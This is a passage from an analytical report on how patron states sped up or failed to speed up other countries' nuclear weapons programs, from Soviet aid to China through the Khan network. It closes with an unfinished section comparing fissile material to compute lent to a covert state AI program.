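| Plutonium reactor and reprocessing plant | Key components for the reprocessing plant, though China made no weapons-grade plutonium until 1966 |
| Design and construction staff | 233 Soviet experts between 1955 and 1959, and training for about 260 Chinese |
| Weapon design | Lectures on a Soviet bomb of 1951 |
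| Model bomb and blueprints | Nothing |
| Missiles | Two trainloads of an obsolete type, with 103 instructors |

Russian sources put the number of Soviet specialists in China's whole nuclear program at 640, but a former Chinese vice minister remembered more than 1,000 in his ministry alone.

Many of these specialists were under orders to limit what they told the Chinese. An official of the Soviet atomic ministry told a group leaving in 1958 to explain how to make the bomb, but each lecturer could discuss only the part of the 1951 design he had worked on. Moscow refused a proposal to share a more advanced design. Some advisers had no instructions about what was secret and, fearing punishment, kept quiet or repeated what was already in the newspapers. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who oversaw China's advanced weapons, concluded that Moscow wanted China to copy outdated equipment while the Soviet Union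 stayed well ahead.

Shen and Xia report that a detailed 2009 study by Liu Yangqiong and Liu Jifeng, of China's National University of Defense Technology, found that the Soviet Union supplied advanced technology for the research reactor but not for the enrichment plant, including its barriers, the parts that separate the isotopes. Kroenig records that China received key enrichment components. Both accounts can be true if Moscow shipped equipment to Lanzhou without teaching China how to make the barriers, the most difficult part.

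### The withdrawal

In the summer of 1958 China shelled Jinmen, an island held by the rival Chinese government on Taiwan, without consulting or warning Moscow. The United States backed Taiwan, and Khrushchev had to extend Soviet nuclear protection to China. During the fighting an American-made air-to-air missile landed unexploded on Chinese territory. China put off Soviet requests to examine it for months, then handed it over without its most important sensor.

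Khrushchev reconsidered sending China the model bomb. Soviet officials first asked China to build a special storeroom for it, then said the storeroom was not secure enough. According to a Russian oral history, the model sat under guard in sealed railway cars for about half a year while nobody gave the order to send or unload it.

The refusal came in a letter of 20 June 1959, translated in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Letter from the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee* (1959). Soviet leaders wrote that they were close to a treaty with the United States and Britain banning nuclear tests, and that Western governments might wreck the talks if they learned of the transfer. They proposed to review the matter in about two years. Meanwhile, Soviet experts would concentrate on helping China produce fissile material. Those experts thought that this would take at least two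 more years and that China would need the weapon data only then.

The Soviet leaders were claiming that the lack of a bomb design was not yet holding up China's program. They had an obvious motive for saying so, but events support the claim. Laderman and colleagues date China's first production of highly enriched uranium to 1964, and China tested a uranium device the same year. Chinese designers therefore had a working design at about the time they had the material, so the missing model probably delayed them little or not at all.

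Losing the engineers hurt the Chinese program much more. Moscow slowed deliveries from late 1959 and tightened the rules on what its specialists could reveal. On 8 July 1960 the five specialists installing equipment at Lanzhou left. The last of the Soviet nuclear staff had gone by 23 August, taking important blueprints with them, although some left documents for their Chinese colleagues.

### Four years alone

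The Soviet Union had promised to help build 30 industrial projects, and nine were complete in September 1960. Designs were finished or nearly finished for 16, and all or most of the equipment had arrived for 13. Nine projects shut down entirely for lack of equipment and materials. Chinese engineers often had to start again because they had not yet mastered the technology. Liu and Liu found that China had to work out the design, production methods and installation of its nuclear fuel plant on its own.

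China kept the people it had trained, the sites the Russians had helped to choose, and whatever equipment had already arrived. Historians disagree about how much these helped. Shen and Xia conclude that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the Soviet agreements. John Lewis and Xue Litai give more weight to the Chinese effort in their 1988 history, *China Builds the Bomb*. Publishers Weekly summarizes the book as saying that the Soviet Union played a critical part in the early stages but China did most of the work without foreign help. Both judgments can be right, because a patron can do a small share of the work and still do the part that would have taken the recipient longest.

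Three forecasts, each by people who knew something of the program, help to put a figure on the delay.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| June 1959 | Soviet experts in China | Fissile material in mid-1961 at the earliest, with continued help |
| Late 1959 | China's nuclear ministry | Mastery of the technology in five years and a stock of bombs in eight, relying on its own efforts |
| April 1962 | American intelligence agencies | No weapons-grade uranium from Lanzhou before 1965 |

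The Chinese plan was the most accurate, since it allowed five years from 1959 and the test took place in 1964. The American estimate, published by the State Department in *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 13–2–62*, was a little too late. According to the National Security Archive, American officials expected China to test a plutonium device, as earlier nuclear powers had, and were startled that it had used enriched uranium. They did not believe that Lanzhou had been running long enough to make it. Soviet equipment at Lanzhou is a likely reason China took the uranium route first, although Beijing also cut some programs after the withdrawal to concentrate on the most urgent.

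The Soviet forecast gives a rough estimate of the time saved. Work that Soviet experts expected to take at least two years with their help took about five, much of it without them. At that slower pace, the progress China made in the twenty months between the October 1957 agreement and the June 1959 letter would have taken about fifty months, so Soviet help in that period would have saved two and a half years. Counting the physicists trained before 1957 and the equipment delivered after June 1959 would raise the figure. But the calculation also assumes that the Soviet departure caused the whole slowdown, although China suffered a catastrophic famine in the same years, and it treats "at least two years" as exactly two. A reasonable estimate of the saving is two to five years.

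Soviet leaders and scientists claimed a far larger saving, of at least fifteen years, according to *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?*, which would put an unaided first test in 1979 or later. China's later progress makes this hard to believe. Laderman and colleagues date its test of a two-stage thermonuclear device, a hydrogen bomb, to December 1966, a little over two years after its first nuclear test. Soviet lecturers had told the Chinese about nothing more advanced than the 1951 fission bomb. A country with designers that good might still have needed many years to build an enrichment plant without help, but probably not fifteen more than it took.

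*Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* goes to the other extreme and argues that foreign aid hindered China in the longer term. The abandoned projects are some evidence for this, because China had planned its industry around deliveries that never came. But most of what it lost in 1960 was help it would not have had without the agreements. The aid could have slowed China down only if Chinese engineers had postponed their own work while they waited for it. They tried to avoid this in missiles, at least. In October 1956 Nie told his staff to prepare an independent program while negotiating for Soviet help, and China's leaders approved the same policy for the bomb in 1959.

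Dependence on a patron also created a security risk. The Nuclear Museum, an American history site, points out that Moscow knew the precise location of every facility it had helped to build. After the two countries fell out, China feared an attack and ordered a new secret weapons design center at Zitong, with many of its buildings underground. Israel was luckier when de Gaulle tried to end French help, because its contractor kept working.

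The Soviet Union gained little by withdrawing its help. An official at its Beijing embassy later called the refusal to supply the model bomb a blunder, saying it came too late to stop the program and left Moscow without leverage. On 3 October 1964, two weeks before China's first nuclear test, Khrushchev told Japanese visitors that the Chinese could explode a bomb because the Soviet Union had taught them how.

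### Why a state would help another get the bomb

Kroenig's explanation of these transfers starts from what a powerful state loses when nuclear weapons spread. Kroenig calls a state powerful relative to another if it could invade the other with ground troops. Once the weaker country has the bomb, the stronger one can no longer safely invade, and its threats to do so lose their force. It may be pulled into regional crises, it has to devote money and attention to watching the new nuclear state, and its allies may need its protection less. A state that could never have invaded faces none of these problems, and may even gain if the bomb constrains a stronger rival.

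This is why he expects help to come from suppliers that are weak relative to the recipient and share an enemy with it. His third condition is that the supplier does not rely on a superpower for its own defense. Superpowers lose most from the spread of nuclear weapons and press other states not to help, so a supplier that depends on one is likely to give way.

Kroenig found no support in his data for economic motives, although many people assume that governments export nuclear technology for money, usually with poor states such as North Korea in mind. His data contain only about half a dozen supplier states, however, so a motive that mattered in two or three sales could easily go undetected.

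France's help to Israel fits his theory well. The two countries shared an enemy in Egypt, France could not seriously threaten to invade Israel, and it was building its own bomb to depend less on Washington. France also charged a high price, but other customers could have paid, so money is a poor explanation of why it chose Israel. France's later sales fit less well. It had no quarrel with India when it agreed to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant, and it also supplied reprocessing technology to Japan, Taiwan and Egypt. Money probably mattered more in those deals. American pressure then helped end the Pakistani deal, as the third condition would suggest.

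China's help to Pakistan is easier to explain, since both countries regarded India as an enemy and China did not rely on the United States for protection. But China was Pakistan's neighbor and much stronger, which made the transfer less likely under the first condition. Part of what Pakistan gave China in return was centrifuge technology, which a measure of the supplier's economic need would miss.

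The theory's weakness is that its first condition only removes a reason to refuse help. Nearly every middle-sized state is too weak to invade a distant customer, and most of them have never helped anyone build a bomb. A shared enemy gives a supplier a reason to help. Where there was no shared enemy, the supplier must have had another reason, and profit is the obvious candidate.

The Soviet Union should have been among the least likely patrons of China, because it was a superpower and could have sent an army across their long border. The two shared an enemy in the United States, but that was also true in 1954, when Khrushchev offered only a research reactor. Shen and Xia think he changed his mind in 1957 to repay Mao for his political support, and that he later withdrew help partly because his position at home was secure by 1958. The timing fits their explanation. An earlier historian, Victor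 Gobarev, saw Khrushchev as a romantic believer in world revolution who gradually realized that Mao might one day turn the weapons on the Soviet Union.

Kroenig's theory explains why the Soviet Union withdrew its help to China better than it explains why the Soviet Union gave it. The former Soviet diplomat Roland Timerbaev wrote that Khrushchev stopped helping because he feared China would drag the Soviet Union into a war with the West, which is one of the dangers Kroenig lists for a powerful supplier. If Khrushchev helped in return for Mao's political support, he took a risk against his country's longer-term interest, and his help lasted only as long as he needed Mao. A recipient in that position would benefit from having the slowest items on its critical path delivered first.

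### The 2026 debate on friendly proliferation

Kroenig's theory implies that the United States, as the strongest military power, would be the least likely country to help others get the bomb. But American strategists are now discussing whether Washington should permit or even help certain allies to acquire nuclear weapons, an idea they call "friendly proliferation." *Friendly Proliferation*, published in 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, draws on interviews with 42 experts at American think tanks and universities. Forty said that people in their circles often discuss the idea. Twenty-one opposed it, and 30 thought a formal change of policy highly unlikely.

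Supporters are mostly conservatives who call themselves realists and people who want fewer American commitments abroad. They argue that allies with their own nuclear weapons would deter China and take some of the burden off American forces. Experts on nuclear weapons were much less sympathetic than experts on grand strategy or particular regions. Before taking office, Elbridge Colby argued that nonproliferation should sometimes give way to the balance of power with China, but as a senior Pentagon official he has said that the United States would "strenuously oppose" proliferation.

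Washington could aid an ally's program directly, or it could offer "silent acquiescence", neither helping nor objecting. Only direct aid would make the United States a patron in the sense used here. CSIS cites secret American technical help to France in the 1970s as a precedent for such aid, but France already had nuclear weapons by then, so the help did not speed up a first bomb. Seven of the experts thought silent acquiescence increasingly plausible. It could still save a recipient time by sparing it sanctions, much as American tolerance did for Pakistan in the 1980s.

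Twenty-three of the 42 experts believed that Washington's traditional refusal to let allies have enrichment and reprocessing technology was already disappearing. They pointed to an October 2025 agreement on nuclear-powered submarines for South Korea and a November 2025 declaration on nuclear cooperation with Saudi Arabia. Fourteen interpreted the submarine agreement as a concession meant to keep South Korea from wanting a bomb.

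Opponents argue that an ally would need American protection for at least a decade while it developed its weapons, which might cost more than present commitments do. They have a reason to stress the delay, and a decade is longer than most of the unaided programs took. They also repeat an argument the American official William Foster made in 1965, that Washington loses influence over an ally once the ally has its own weapons. Moscow's experience with China after 1960 supports this argument.

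### Russia and North Korea

The closest present parallel to the Soviet-Chinese relationship is Russia's with North Korea, which has sent shells, missiles and soldiers for Russia's war in Ukraine. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the mandate of the United Nations experts who monitored sanctions on North Korea, ending their work, so most public claims about what Russia has given in return come from governments that oppose both countries. South Korea's national security adviser said in November 2024 that Russia had supplied air-defense equipment and missiles. In January 2025 the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said that Russia intended to share advanced satellite technology. Eleven governments, including those of the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up a monitoring team to replace the UN experts. In its first report, in May 2025, the team said that Russia had also supplied jamming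 equipment, refined oil beyond the UN limit, and data from the use of North Korean missiles in Ukraine, which had helped make the missiles more accurate.

None of these items is sensitive nuclear assistance in Kroenig's sense. They could make North Korea's existing weapons more dangerous without letting it build more of them. Laderman and colleagues found that a shortage of fissile material still limits the number and types of weapons North Korea can make. Most of the nine other programs they studied overcame such shortages by stockpiling early or getting outside help. Their finding is about arsenal size, so it offers little evidence about how fast a state gets its first weapon. It suggests that Russia could expand North Korea's arsenal most by supplying fissile material or the means to produce it. North Korea is also expanding its own enrichment, so such help would matter less each year.

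Only some of Kroenig's conditions favor Russian help to North Korea. The two countries share an enemy in the United States, and Russia has little reason to give way to American pressure. But Russia is far stronger than North Korea and borders it, so it would lose some freedom of action if its neighbor's arsenal grew. Khrushchev was in much the same position in 1957. He was indebted to China, a weaker neighbor, and gave it real but second-rate technology until he no longer needed its support.

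## Assisted programs that failed: Yugoslavia, Iraq, Libya and Syria

Yugoslavia, Iraq, Libya and Syria all received foreign nuclear help, but none of them built a weapon. China, Israel and Pakistan also had help and succeeded, so their histories alone cannot show how often such help fails. The political scientist Jacques Hymans, who has studied Yugoslavia and Iraq in detail, thinks that a recipient often gains much less than its supplier gives, and sometimes ends up worse off.

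### Giving and getting

Hymans calls the usual assumption about foreign assistance the "give-get" model, in which the recipient gets whatever the supplier gives. Development planners made a similar assumption in the 1950s, but science did not pass to poor countries as easily as they expected, and researchers on technology transfer have since identified several reasons.

Suppliers often cannot or will not pass on their tacit knowledge. Hymans cites the Soviet specialists in China, who were reluctant to share theirs. Recipients may also lack what researchers call absorptive capacity, the ability to learn from the help they receive. A badly organized technical service might learn only to run a finished plant.

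Foreign assistance can also lead scientists to emigrate. The staff of a foreign laboratory that has hosted a young physicist know how good he is, and he knows he can get a job there. In the 1970s United Nations researchers called this loss of skilled people "reverse transfer of technology". In a small country with few physicists, losing a handful could outweigh the benefit of donated equipment.

Hymans explains the scientists' choices with a theory by the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued that people in a failing organization can put up with it, complain or leave. Foreign ties make it harder to put up with a failing program, because a scientist with an international reputation would have to stop publishing and do secret work that his colleagues abroad think dishonorable. They also make it easier to leave and safer to complain, since a government hesitates to punish someone with famous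 friends. Leaders who notice this start to distrust their best scientists and encourage others to inform on them, which damages the program further. Hymans expects these effects mainly in badly managed programs in developing countries. He thinks India and China had enough scientists to absorb the losses.

### Why later projects did worse

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), Hymans counts 17 states that made a dedicated attempt to build a nuclear weapon (or, in India's case, a "peaceful" explosive). The seven that started before 1970 all succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that have started since, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea succeeded, after an average of about 17 years, and Iran's project was unfinished when he wrote. The other six (Libya, South Korea, Yugoslavia, Brazil, Iraq and Syria) ended their projects without a weapon. Hymans is unsure that Syria's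 effort was over, but even without it, half of the ten failed.

The average of 17 years comes from only three projects, and South Africa's took five years. Hymans dates North Korea's success to 2009 because he considers its 2006 test a failure, but using 2006 would lower the average by only a year. He admits every list of such projects is unreliable but says the other lists show the same trend.

Experience with nuclear technology does not explain the trend. Most of the later states had run a research reactor for years before they tried to build a bomb, while the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had started with almost no experience. Hymans blames management. He argues that scientists work well when leaders give them ample resources, let them control their own work and win their commitment, usually through national pride. Leaders in states with strong, rule-bound institutions tend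 to do this, while leaders in what he calls neo-patrimonial states, where power depends on personal ties to the ruler, tend to interfere.

Three reviewers discussed the book in a 2013 roundtable (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*). All of them accepted that bad management had slowed weapons projects, but Fuhrmann pointed out that the Soviet Union and Mao's China were both neo-patrimonial and both succeeded quickly. The United States, the fastest of all, scored lower than Britain, France, South Africa and Israel on the index of government capacity that Hymans used. In his reply, Hymans called the index very crude and said that institutions do not determine outcomes, since in China Marshal Nie Rongzhen had shielded his scientists from political interference. This defense is fair, but it makes the theory harder to use for prediction, because an outsider may not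 know whether a regime has someone like Nie.

The slowdown also began around the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and governments later tightened their export controls. In an interview about the book (Keck, *Jacques E. C. Hymans*), Hymans accepted that such controls have had an effect in recent years but still ranked the states' own failings as the main cause. Nobody has measured how much of the slowdown each explains.

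### Yugoslavia

Yugoslavia stood between the two Cold War blocs and received nuclear help from both. In 1956 the Soviet Union agreed to build a research reactor at Vinča, near Belgrade, and to supply its fuel without conditions. In 1960 the United States offered a smaller reactor for an institute in Slovenia and $150,000 worth of equipment for a laboratory that could extract plutonium on an experimental scale. Norwegian engineers trained Yugoslavs in reprocessing from 1962, and in 1966 the staff at Vinča separated their first small quantities of plutonium.

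Yugoslavia's program had been doing well before most of this help arrived. Gunnar Randers, the Norwegian who later arranged Israel's heavy water, visited in 1952 and was amazed at how much equipment the Yugoslavs had built from scratch. He thought only a lack of money kept them from matching Norway.

Foreign fellowships then gave Yugoslav scientists a way to leave the country. During the 1950s, 440 of them trained abroad. Most came home, but Hymans, who interviewed several of the scientists, found that many of the most talented did not. One physicist who stayed in North America had noticed that Yugoslavs who returned rarely got leading jobs. Senior people left too, usually after losing political fights. Of the seven men who led the three main institutes in the program's first decade, six had resigned by 1961, and four of those six had left the country. The seventh resigned and emigrated in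 1964.

Stevan Dedijer, who had been the top administrator at Vinča, lost his post after his brother broke with the party line. He then published articles in the American *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that argued science could not flourish without democracy and attacked the nuclear ambitions of developing countries. The government took away his passport, but Tito, Yugoslavia's ruler, let him emigrate in 1961 after Sweden's prime minister intervened. Ivan Supek, the founder of the Zagreb institute, stayed and campaigned against the government's nuclear plans for years. He said he had used his international fame to make himself hard to remove. Dragoslav Popović returned from Norway to Vinča, but in 1961 he left to run the inspection division of the IAEA, where he helped persuade his own country to accept inspections.

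In 1974, a few weeks after India's nuclear test, Tito ordered his officials to build a bomb, although Yugoslavia had recently joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ivo Slaus, a physicist at the meeting, thought the order was a bluff or a megalomaniac idea. Less than a month later he left for a research post in Washington that he had already arranged. The project made essentially no progress before Tito died in 1980, and it ended in 1987.

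Hymans blames the failure mainly on poor organization and says that foreign ties made it worse and harder to reverse. Aleksandar Ranković, the head of the secret police, ran the nuclear commission and replaced the directors of all three institutes around 1958. He also backed a uranium mine that closed three years after it opened. The early departures support Hymans's argument about foreign ties, because few of those scientists could have left the country without a scholarship or contacts abroad. The later departures support it less, because they were as much a result of the program's collapse as a cause of it. The government opened its borders around 1965 and halved the nuclear budget in 1966, and scientists then left in large numbers. By 1968 a fifth of the scientific staff at Vinča were working abroad.

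The government had also lost interest for a time. In 1961 an order, apparently from Tito himself, stopped the planning of a reactor to make plutonium for bombs, and Yugoslavia hardly tried to build a weapon until the 1974 order. The loss of scientists helps explain why Tito could not restart the effort, but not why Yugoslavia built no weapon between the two orders.

### Iraq

In the 1970s Italy supplied Iraq with reprocessing technology, and France supplied the Osiraq research reactor, which Israeli aircraft destroyed in June 1981. The raid erased any time this help might have saved on the plutonium route, but the Iraqi program continued. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer writes in War on the Rocks' *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* that Saddam Hussein became more determined afterwards. Hymans calls it a myth that the raid delayed Iraq, and he dates its dedicated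 weapons project from 1982. Jo and Gartzke date the program from 1973, which makes the raid look more like a setback.

Saddam told his officials not to seek foreign help for the weapons program. In 1985 his leading scientists promised a major breakthrough by 1990, without saying what it would be. By 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline, but nobody wanted to tell Saddam. When they could no longer hide the delay, they blamed another agency, run by Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel. Saddam then put Kamel in charge of the program.

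Historians disagree about what went wrong in Iraq. Gaurav Kampani, one of the roundtable's reviewers, notes that the scientists made little progress between 1981 and 1987, even though Saddam mostly left them alone. He blames Iraq's shortage of skilled staff, its weak industry, and the chief scientist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, who kept his teams from sharing information and preferred his own technique to a proven one. Kampani questions whether the way Saddam ruled was the problem, since the same regime succeeded with missiles and chemical weapons.

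Hymans thinks the worst damage came after Kamel took over in May 1987. Kamel dropped the enrichment method the scientists had been working on, switched to centrifuges and set impossible deadlines. *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, Hibbs's (2013) review of the book, reports that Iraq spent about a billion dollars but had no enriched uranium from the centrifuges by the end of the 1991 Gulf War. Braut-Hegghammer thinks the reorganization was beginning to work. Kamel had ignored Saddam's rule and was buying equipment from Germany and other countries. She writes that Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait in 1990.

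Braut-Hegghammer also says that Kamel lied when he told Saddam in late 1990 that Iraq was on the threshold of a bomb. She and Hymans therefore agree that Iraq had not succeeded by then. They disagree about how the next five years would have gone, which nobody can settle. But the program stalled when it had the least foreign help and, by her account, revived when purchases resumed, so Iraq is weak evidence that foreign help does not work.

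### Libya

Libya's program lasted 33 years by Hymans's count, longer than that of any other state that gave up. Muammar Gaddafi had dismantled most of the country's institutions in the 1970s and, according to Braut-Hegghammer, could not train enough scientists. He hired foreigners, including many Egyptians, some of whom went on strike during a conflict between Libya and Egypt in 1977. Libyan scientists often failed to come to work, and the government could hardly dismiss them because it had so few. The scientists worked on centrifuges throughout the 1980s without result. Technicians left some imported equipment in its packaging because they feared the unsteady electricity supply would ruin it, and sand clogged the pipes of the Soviet-supplied research reactor.

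From 1997 Libya tried to solve these problems by ordering nearly everything it needed from A. Q. Khan, who had turned the network that bought parts for Pakistan's enrichment plant into one that sold them. According to Daniel Salisbury's *AQ Khan Redux* (RUSI, 2023), the order included an enrichment plant of 10,000 centrifuges, which needed around a million parts, as well as uranium hexafluoride and a weapon design. A factory in Malaysia made many of the parts. Some machines came second-hand from Pakistan, and Khan had to replace some goods because their quality was so poor. The CIA believed he had charged Libya $100 million, but when American officials mentioned that figure, the Libyans said they had thought the price was $200 million.

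On 4 October 2003 American and Italian authorities removed five containers of centrifuge parts from the *BBC China*, a German-flagged ship bound for Tripoli. When Gaddafi publicly gave up his weapons programs that December, much of what Khan had supplied had barely been unpacked.

The unopened crates suggest that Libya could not have used the plant even if all of it had arrived. However, the program stopped while deliveries were still under way, as the seized cargo was only the fourth shipment from the Malaysian factory. Libya had been dealing with Khan for about six years, whereas Pakistan, with Khan himself running the work, took about eight years from his offer of help to its first bomb-grade uranium. Given its record in the 1980s, Libya would probably have failed even with more time, but the program ended too early to be sure.

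### Khan's network as a supplier

Whether Libya had a patron depends on whether Pakistan's government knew what Khan was selling. Kroenig counts the sales as state assistance because he believes senior officials backed them. Christopher Clary disagrees in a thesis described in the Federation of American Scientists' *A Study of the AQ Khan Network*. He traces the business to Pakistan's own procurement network of the 1970s and 1980s, but says that by the time of the sales it lay "outside of state oversight and control". Salisbury calls it a hybrid of state and private suppliers. According to Carnegie, an American think tank, the network's members came from at least nine countries, including Germany, Malaysia, South Africa, Switzerland and Turkey.

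The help Libya received is better described as private than as state assistance. The centrifuge designs came from Pakistan's state program, but a commercial factory made many of the parts and Khan sold the package for profit. Much of the evidence that Pakistani leaders approved comes from Khan, who wanted to share the blame. The help to North Korea is harder to classify. Moving both states into the unassisted group would barely change the success rates calculated from Miller's list. The rate for assisted states would fall from 40 to 38 percent, and the rate for the rest would rise from 43 to 44 percent.

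After the discovery of the network, Chaim Braun and Christopher Chyba warned in 2004 of "proliferation rings", in which developing countries would trade nuclear technology among themselves, so that controlling exports from rich countries would no longer be enough. The Wilson Quarterly's *Coping with the Nuclear Genie* summarizes their argument. Montgomery (2005), in *Ringing in Proliferation*, replied that the networks were less effective than people feared. He found that Iran, North Korea and Libya had not been able to shorten their development times significantly because they lacked tacit knowledge.

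Montgomery also thought that this difficulty had shaped the networks, because recipients who could not easily master what they bought could not easily pass it on, and so the trade ran through a few central suppliers such as Pakistan. The political science blog Duck of Minerva quotes him calling this a "hub-and-spoke" structure. He concluded that governments should concentrate on the hubs, using benefits and credible threats, and should not try to overthrow the regimes that bought from them.

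Montgomery's judgment on speed has held up fairly well for Iran. Iran received centrifuge drawings and samples in the late 1980s, and by 2012 it had only recently begun enriching uranium to 20 percent, still well short of bomb grade. It has progressed much further since then, and Salisbury counts at least ten models of Iranian centrifuge and thousands of kilograms of enriched material. North Korea fits his judgment less well. It received around two dozen centrifuges from Khan in about 2000 and showed an American visitor a plant with some 2,000 machines in 2010, which is quick compared with the fourteen-year average in the American laboratory survey. But both countries also bought a great deal on their own, and experts still disagree about how much Khan's help mattered.

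### Syria

North Korea supplied Syria with a nuclear reactor, and Israel bombed it in 2007 while it was under construction. Hymans dates the project from 2001 but warns that its starting date and purpose are uncertain. Even with a finished reactor, Syria would have needed a reprocessing plant.

Syria's project had little time to fail because of domestic problems. If it began in 2001, it lasted six years. Israel, with French engineers on site and a reprocessing plant in the contract, needed about nine years from the start of construction at Dimona to its first device. Braut-Hegghammer thinks Syria would be unlikely to succeed if it tried again, because she regards it as a weak state under a personal dictator, but the reactor's history neither confirms nor refutes this.

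### What stopped each program

The table sorts the causes by how much each seems to have mattered. These are judgments based on the histories above, and Iraq's row is the most open to dispute.

| Program | Organization | Departure of experts | Discovery or attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yugoslavia | Main cause | Made the damage hard to reverse | No part |
| Iraq | Main cause of delay in the 1980s | Little part | Raid of 1981, then the war of 1991, which ended it |
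| Libya | Main cause | Never had enough experts to lose | Seizure of 2003 hastened the end |
| Syria | Unclear | Unclear | Air strike ended it |

Only Yugoslavia clearly lost its experts through foreign ties. Fuhrmann said in his review that he struggled to think of another case, and he listed ten states with neo-patrimonial tendencies that had pursued the bomb. Hymans's broader point about management is better supported, since it fits Yugoslavia and Libya well and Iraq at least in part. But foreign military force ended the work in Iraq and Syria, and a better-run program would have been just as vulnerable to bombing.

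### Did help give the programs away?

Khan's network exposed Libya because American and British intelligence had informants inside the network. The seizure gave them physical proof they could show Gaddafi without revealing those sources. Libya could not have protected itself by being more careful at home, because the leak was on the supplier's side. The hub structure Montgomery described made this worse for customers, since anyone who infiltrated the hub could learn about all of them.

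Iraq's purchases also exposed its program, but this did less to stop it. Hibbs reports that Kamel's use of black-market suppliers opened the centrifuge program to foreign scrutiny. Yet Braut-Hegghammer uses Iraq as an example of how outsiders can remain unaware of a growing threat. Other governments did not understand the traces left by foreign suppliers or act on them in time, and it took a war over Kuwait to end the program.

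Yugoslavia received foreign help openly, and this may have concealed its weapons program slightly. A country with research reactors and a plutonium laboratory has an innocent reason to employ the people a weapons project needs. But the help also discouraged weapons work. Hymans told Keck that Yugoslav scientists were nervous about joining a secret project because exposure would have cut them off from colleagues abroad.

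Relying on a single state supplier probably helped Syria keep its program secret at first. Buying a reactor from North Korea avoided the many commercial orders that let foreign intelligence services observe the Iraqi and Libyan programs. But a foreign service could learn of the project by watching either Syria or North Korea. A reactor is also a large building that is hard to hide from the air, so even if the North Koreans revealed nothing, Syria had to finish the reactor before somebody recognized it.

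### Would they have done worse alone?

A program that never finishes has no completion date, so the time saved by foreign help can't be calculated. The alternative is to compare how far the program got with how far it would have got without help. Fuhrmann thinks Iraq, Libya and Syria would probably have had a better chance of success, or moved faster, if civil assistance had given them more trained people. This suggests that they failed partly because they received too little help.

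Hymans replied that Fuhrmann had overstated his position. He claims that badly run programs gain far less from help than well-run ones and may end up worse off, not that help always harms them. He also cited a statistical study by Montgomery that found no benefit from help. Bleek's models showed no benefit either, but Bleek suspected that some unmeasured cause explained the result. Hymans argues that India's success with foreign help fits his view because India had strong institutions.

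Fuhrmann's argument is convincing for Libya. Libyan scientists had achieved nothing with centrifuges on their own, so even crates of unused parts put the country ahead of where it would have been. The case that assistance did harm is strongest for Yugoslavia, where the program was improving before the foreign fellowships began and scientists used them to leave. Even there, Randers's visit suggests that the program needed money. Its leading physicists had trained in Paris, Berlin and Leipzig, but there were few of them, and they probably could not have built a bomb without more trained staff and foreign reactors.

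The help Yugoslavia received also differed from the help given to Israel and Pakistan. Yugoslavia does not appear on Kroenig's list of states that received sensitive nuclear assistance. Its American laboratory equipment and Norwegian training did concern reprocessing, which is relevant to weapons, but nobody built it a plant that could produce plutonium in quantity, as France did for Israel. Of the four states whose programs failed, only Libya ordered all the main parts of a weapons program, and it bought them from a network that could ship machines but not the skilled staff to run them. The four cases do not show whether a badly managed state would still fail if a committed patron built the whole plant and stayed to run it.

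## Computing power from a patron state

Patron states sped up nuclear programs the most when they helped with fissile material. Compute is the nearest equivalent for a covert AI program, and a patron could supply it if the program was short of it.

No treaty on AI exists, so no state has yet run a secret program in breach of one. The figures below come from ordinary trade and from the enforcement of American export controls, which are one country's law. They give a fair idea of how much compute exists and how fast it can cross a border, though a patron working in secret would probably move less.

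### How well the comparison holds

Like fissile material, advanced AI chips come from very few producers. American companies design most of them, and factories mostly in Taiwan make them. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* describes a July 2025 letter from John Moolenaar, a Republican who heads a House of Representatives panel on China. According to the letter, American companies planned to deploy over 14 million AI processors that year, while China's SMIC would probably make 200,000 of the Ascend 910B, a chip designed by the Chinese company Huawei. These figures call for some caution because Moolenaar wanted tighter export controls and the Chinese figure assumes that output had not grown since 2024. But even if SMIC made ten times as many, the American total would still be about seven times as large.

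Some of China's progress may also have depended on foreign suppliers. Reuters' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips* reports Moolenaar's claim that Huawei's recent gains came from a chip it obtained illegally from suppliers in Taiwan and South Korea through shell companies.

Most other countries could not make an advanced AI chip, but a covert AI program might still finish without a patron, because the state could use chips it had bought before the agreement, or smuggle more. The time a patron saves is the difference between how long the program would take with those chips and with the patron's.

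Compute is easier to obtain than fissile material, and a patron that lends it can more easily withdraw it. Governments guard weapons-grade uranium and almost never sell it, but companies sell AI chips by the million for civilian work, so a recipient probably owns some already. Pakistan could store 50 kilograms of Chinese uranium and still have enough for two bombs three years later, whereas a patron that lends compute can keep the machines in its own country and cut off access at any time.

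Unlike uranium, chips also become less useful as leading models require more compute. The research organization Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a gift of chips sufficient to train a leading model this year would provide only a fifth of the compute needed for one next year. An agreement that slowed the other parties would also slow this growth, so the gift would stay useful for longer.

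### One training run

The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of produced Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025. It took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI put the work at 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100, the chip that researchers commonly use as a unit of computing power. Dividing the operations by the number of seconds in those hours gives the useful work that each chip did:

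$$\frac{5\times10^{26}}{246\times10^{6}\times 3600}\approx 5.6\times10^{14}\ \text{operations per second}.$$

At that rate, 20,000 H100s would take about 17 months to repeat the run, and 100,000 would take a little over three. These times could be well off, because both of Epoch's estimates rest largely on public statements by xAI, which are often vague. A team new to running large clusters might also get less out of each chip. If it got 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second from each, 20,000 chips would need about two years and 100,000 about five months.

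Suppose a patron lends 100,000 H100s to a recipient that already has some of its own, and the recipient can use them all together.

| Recipient's own H100s | Run without help | Run with 100,000 more | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
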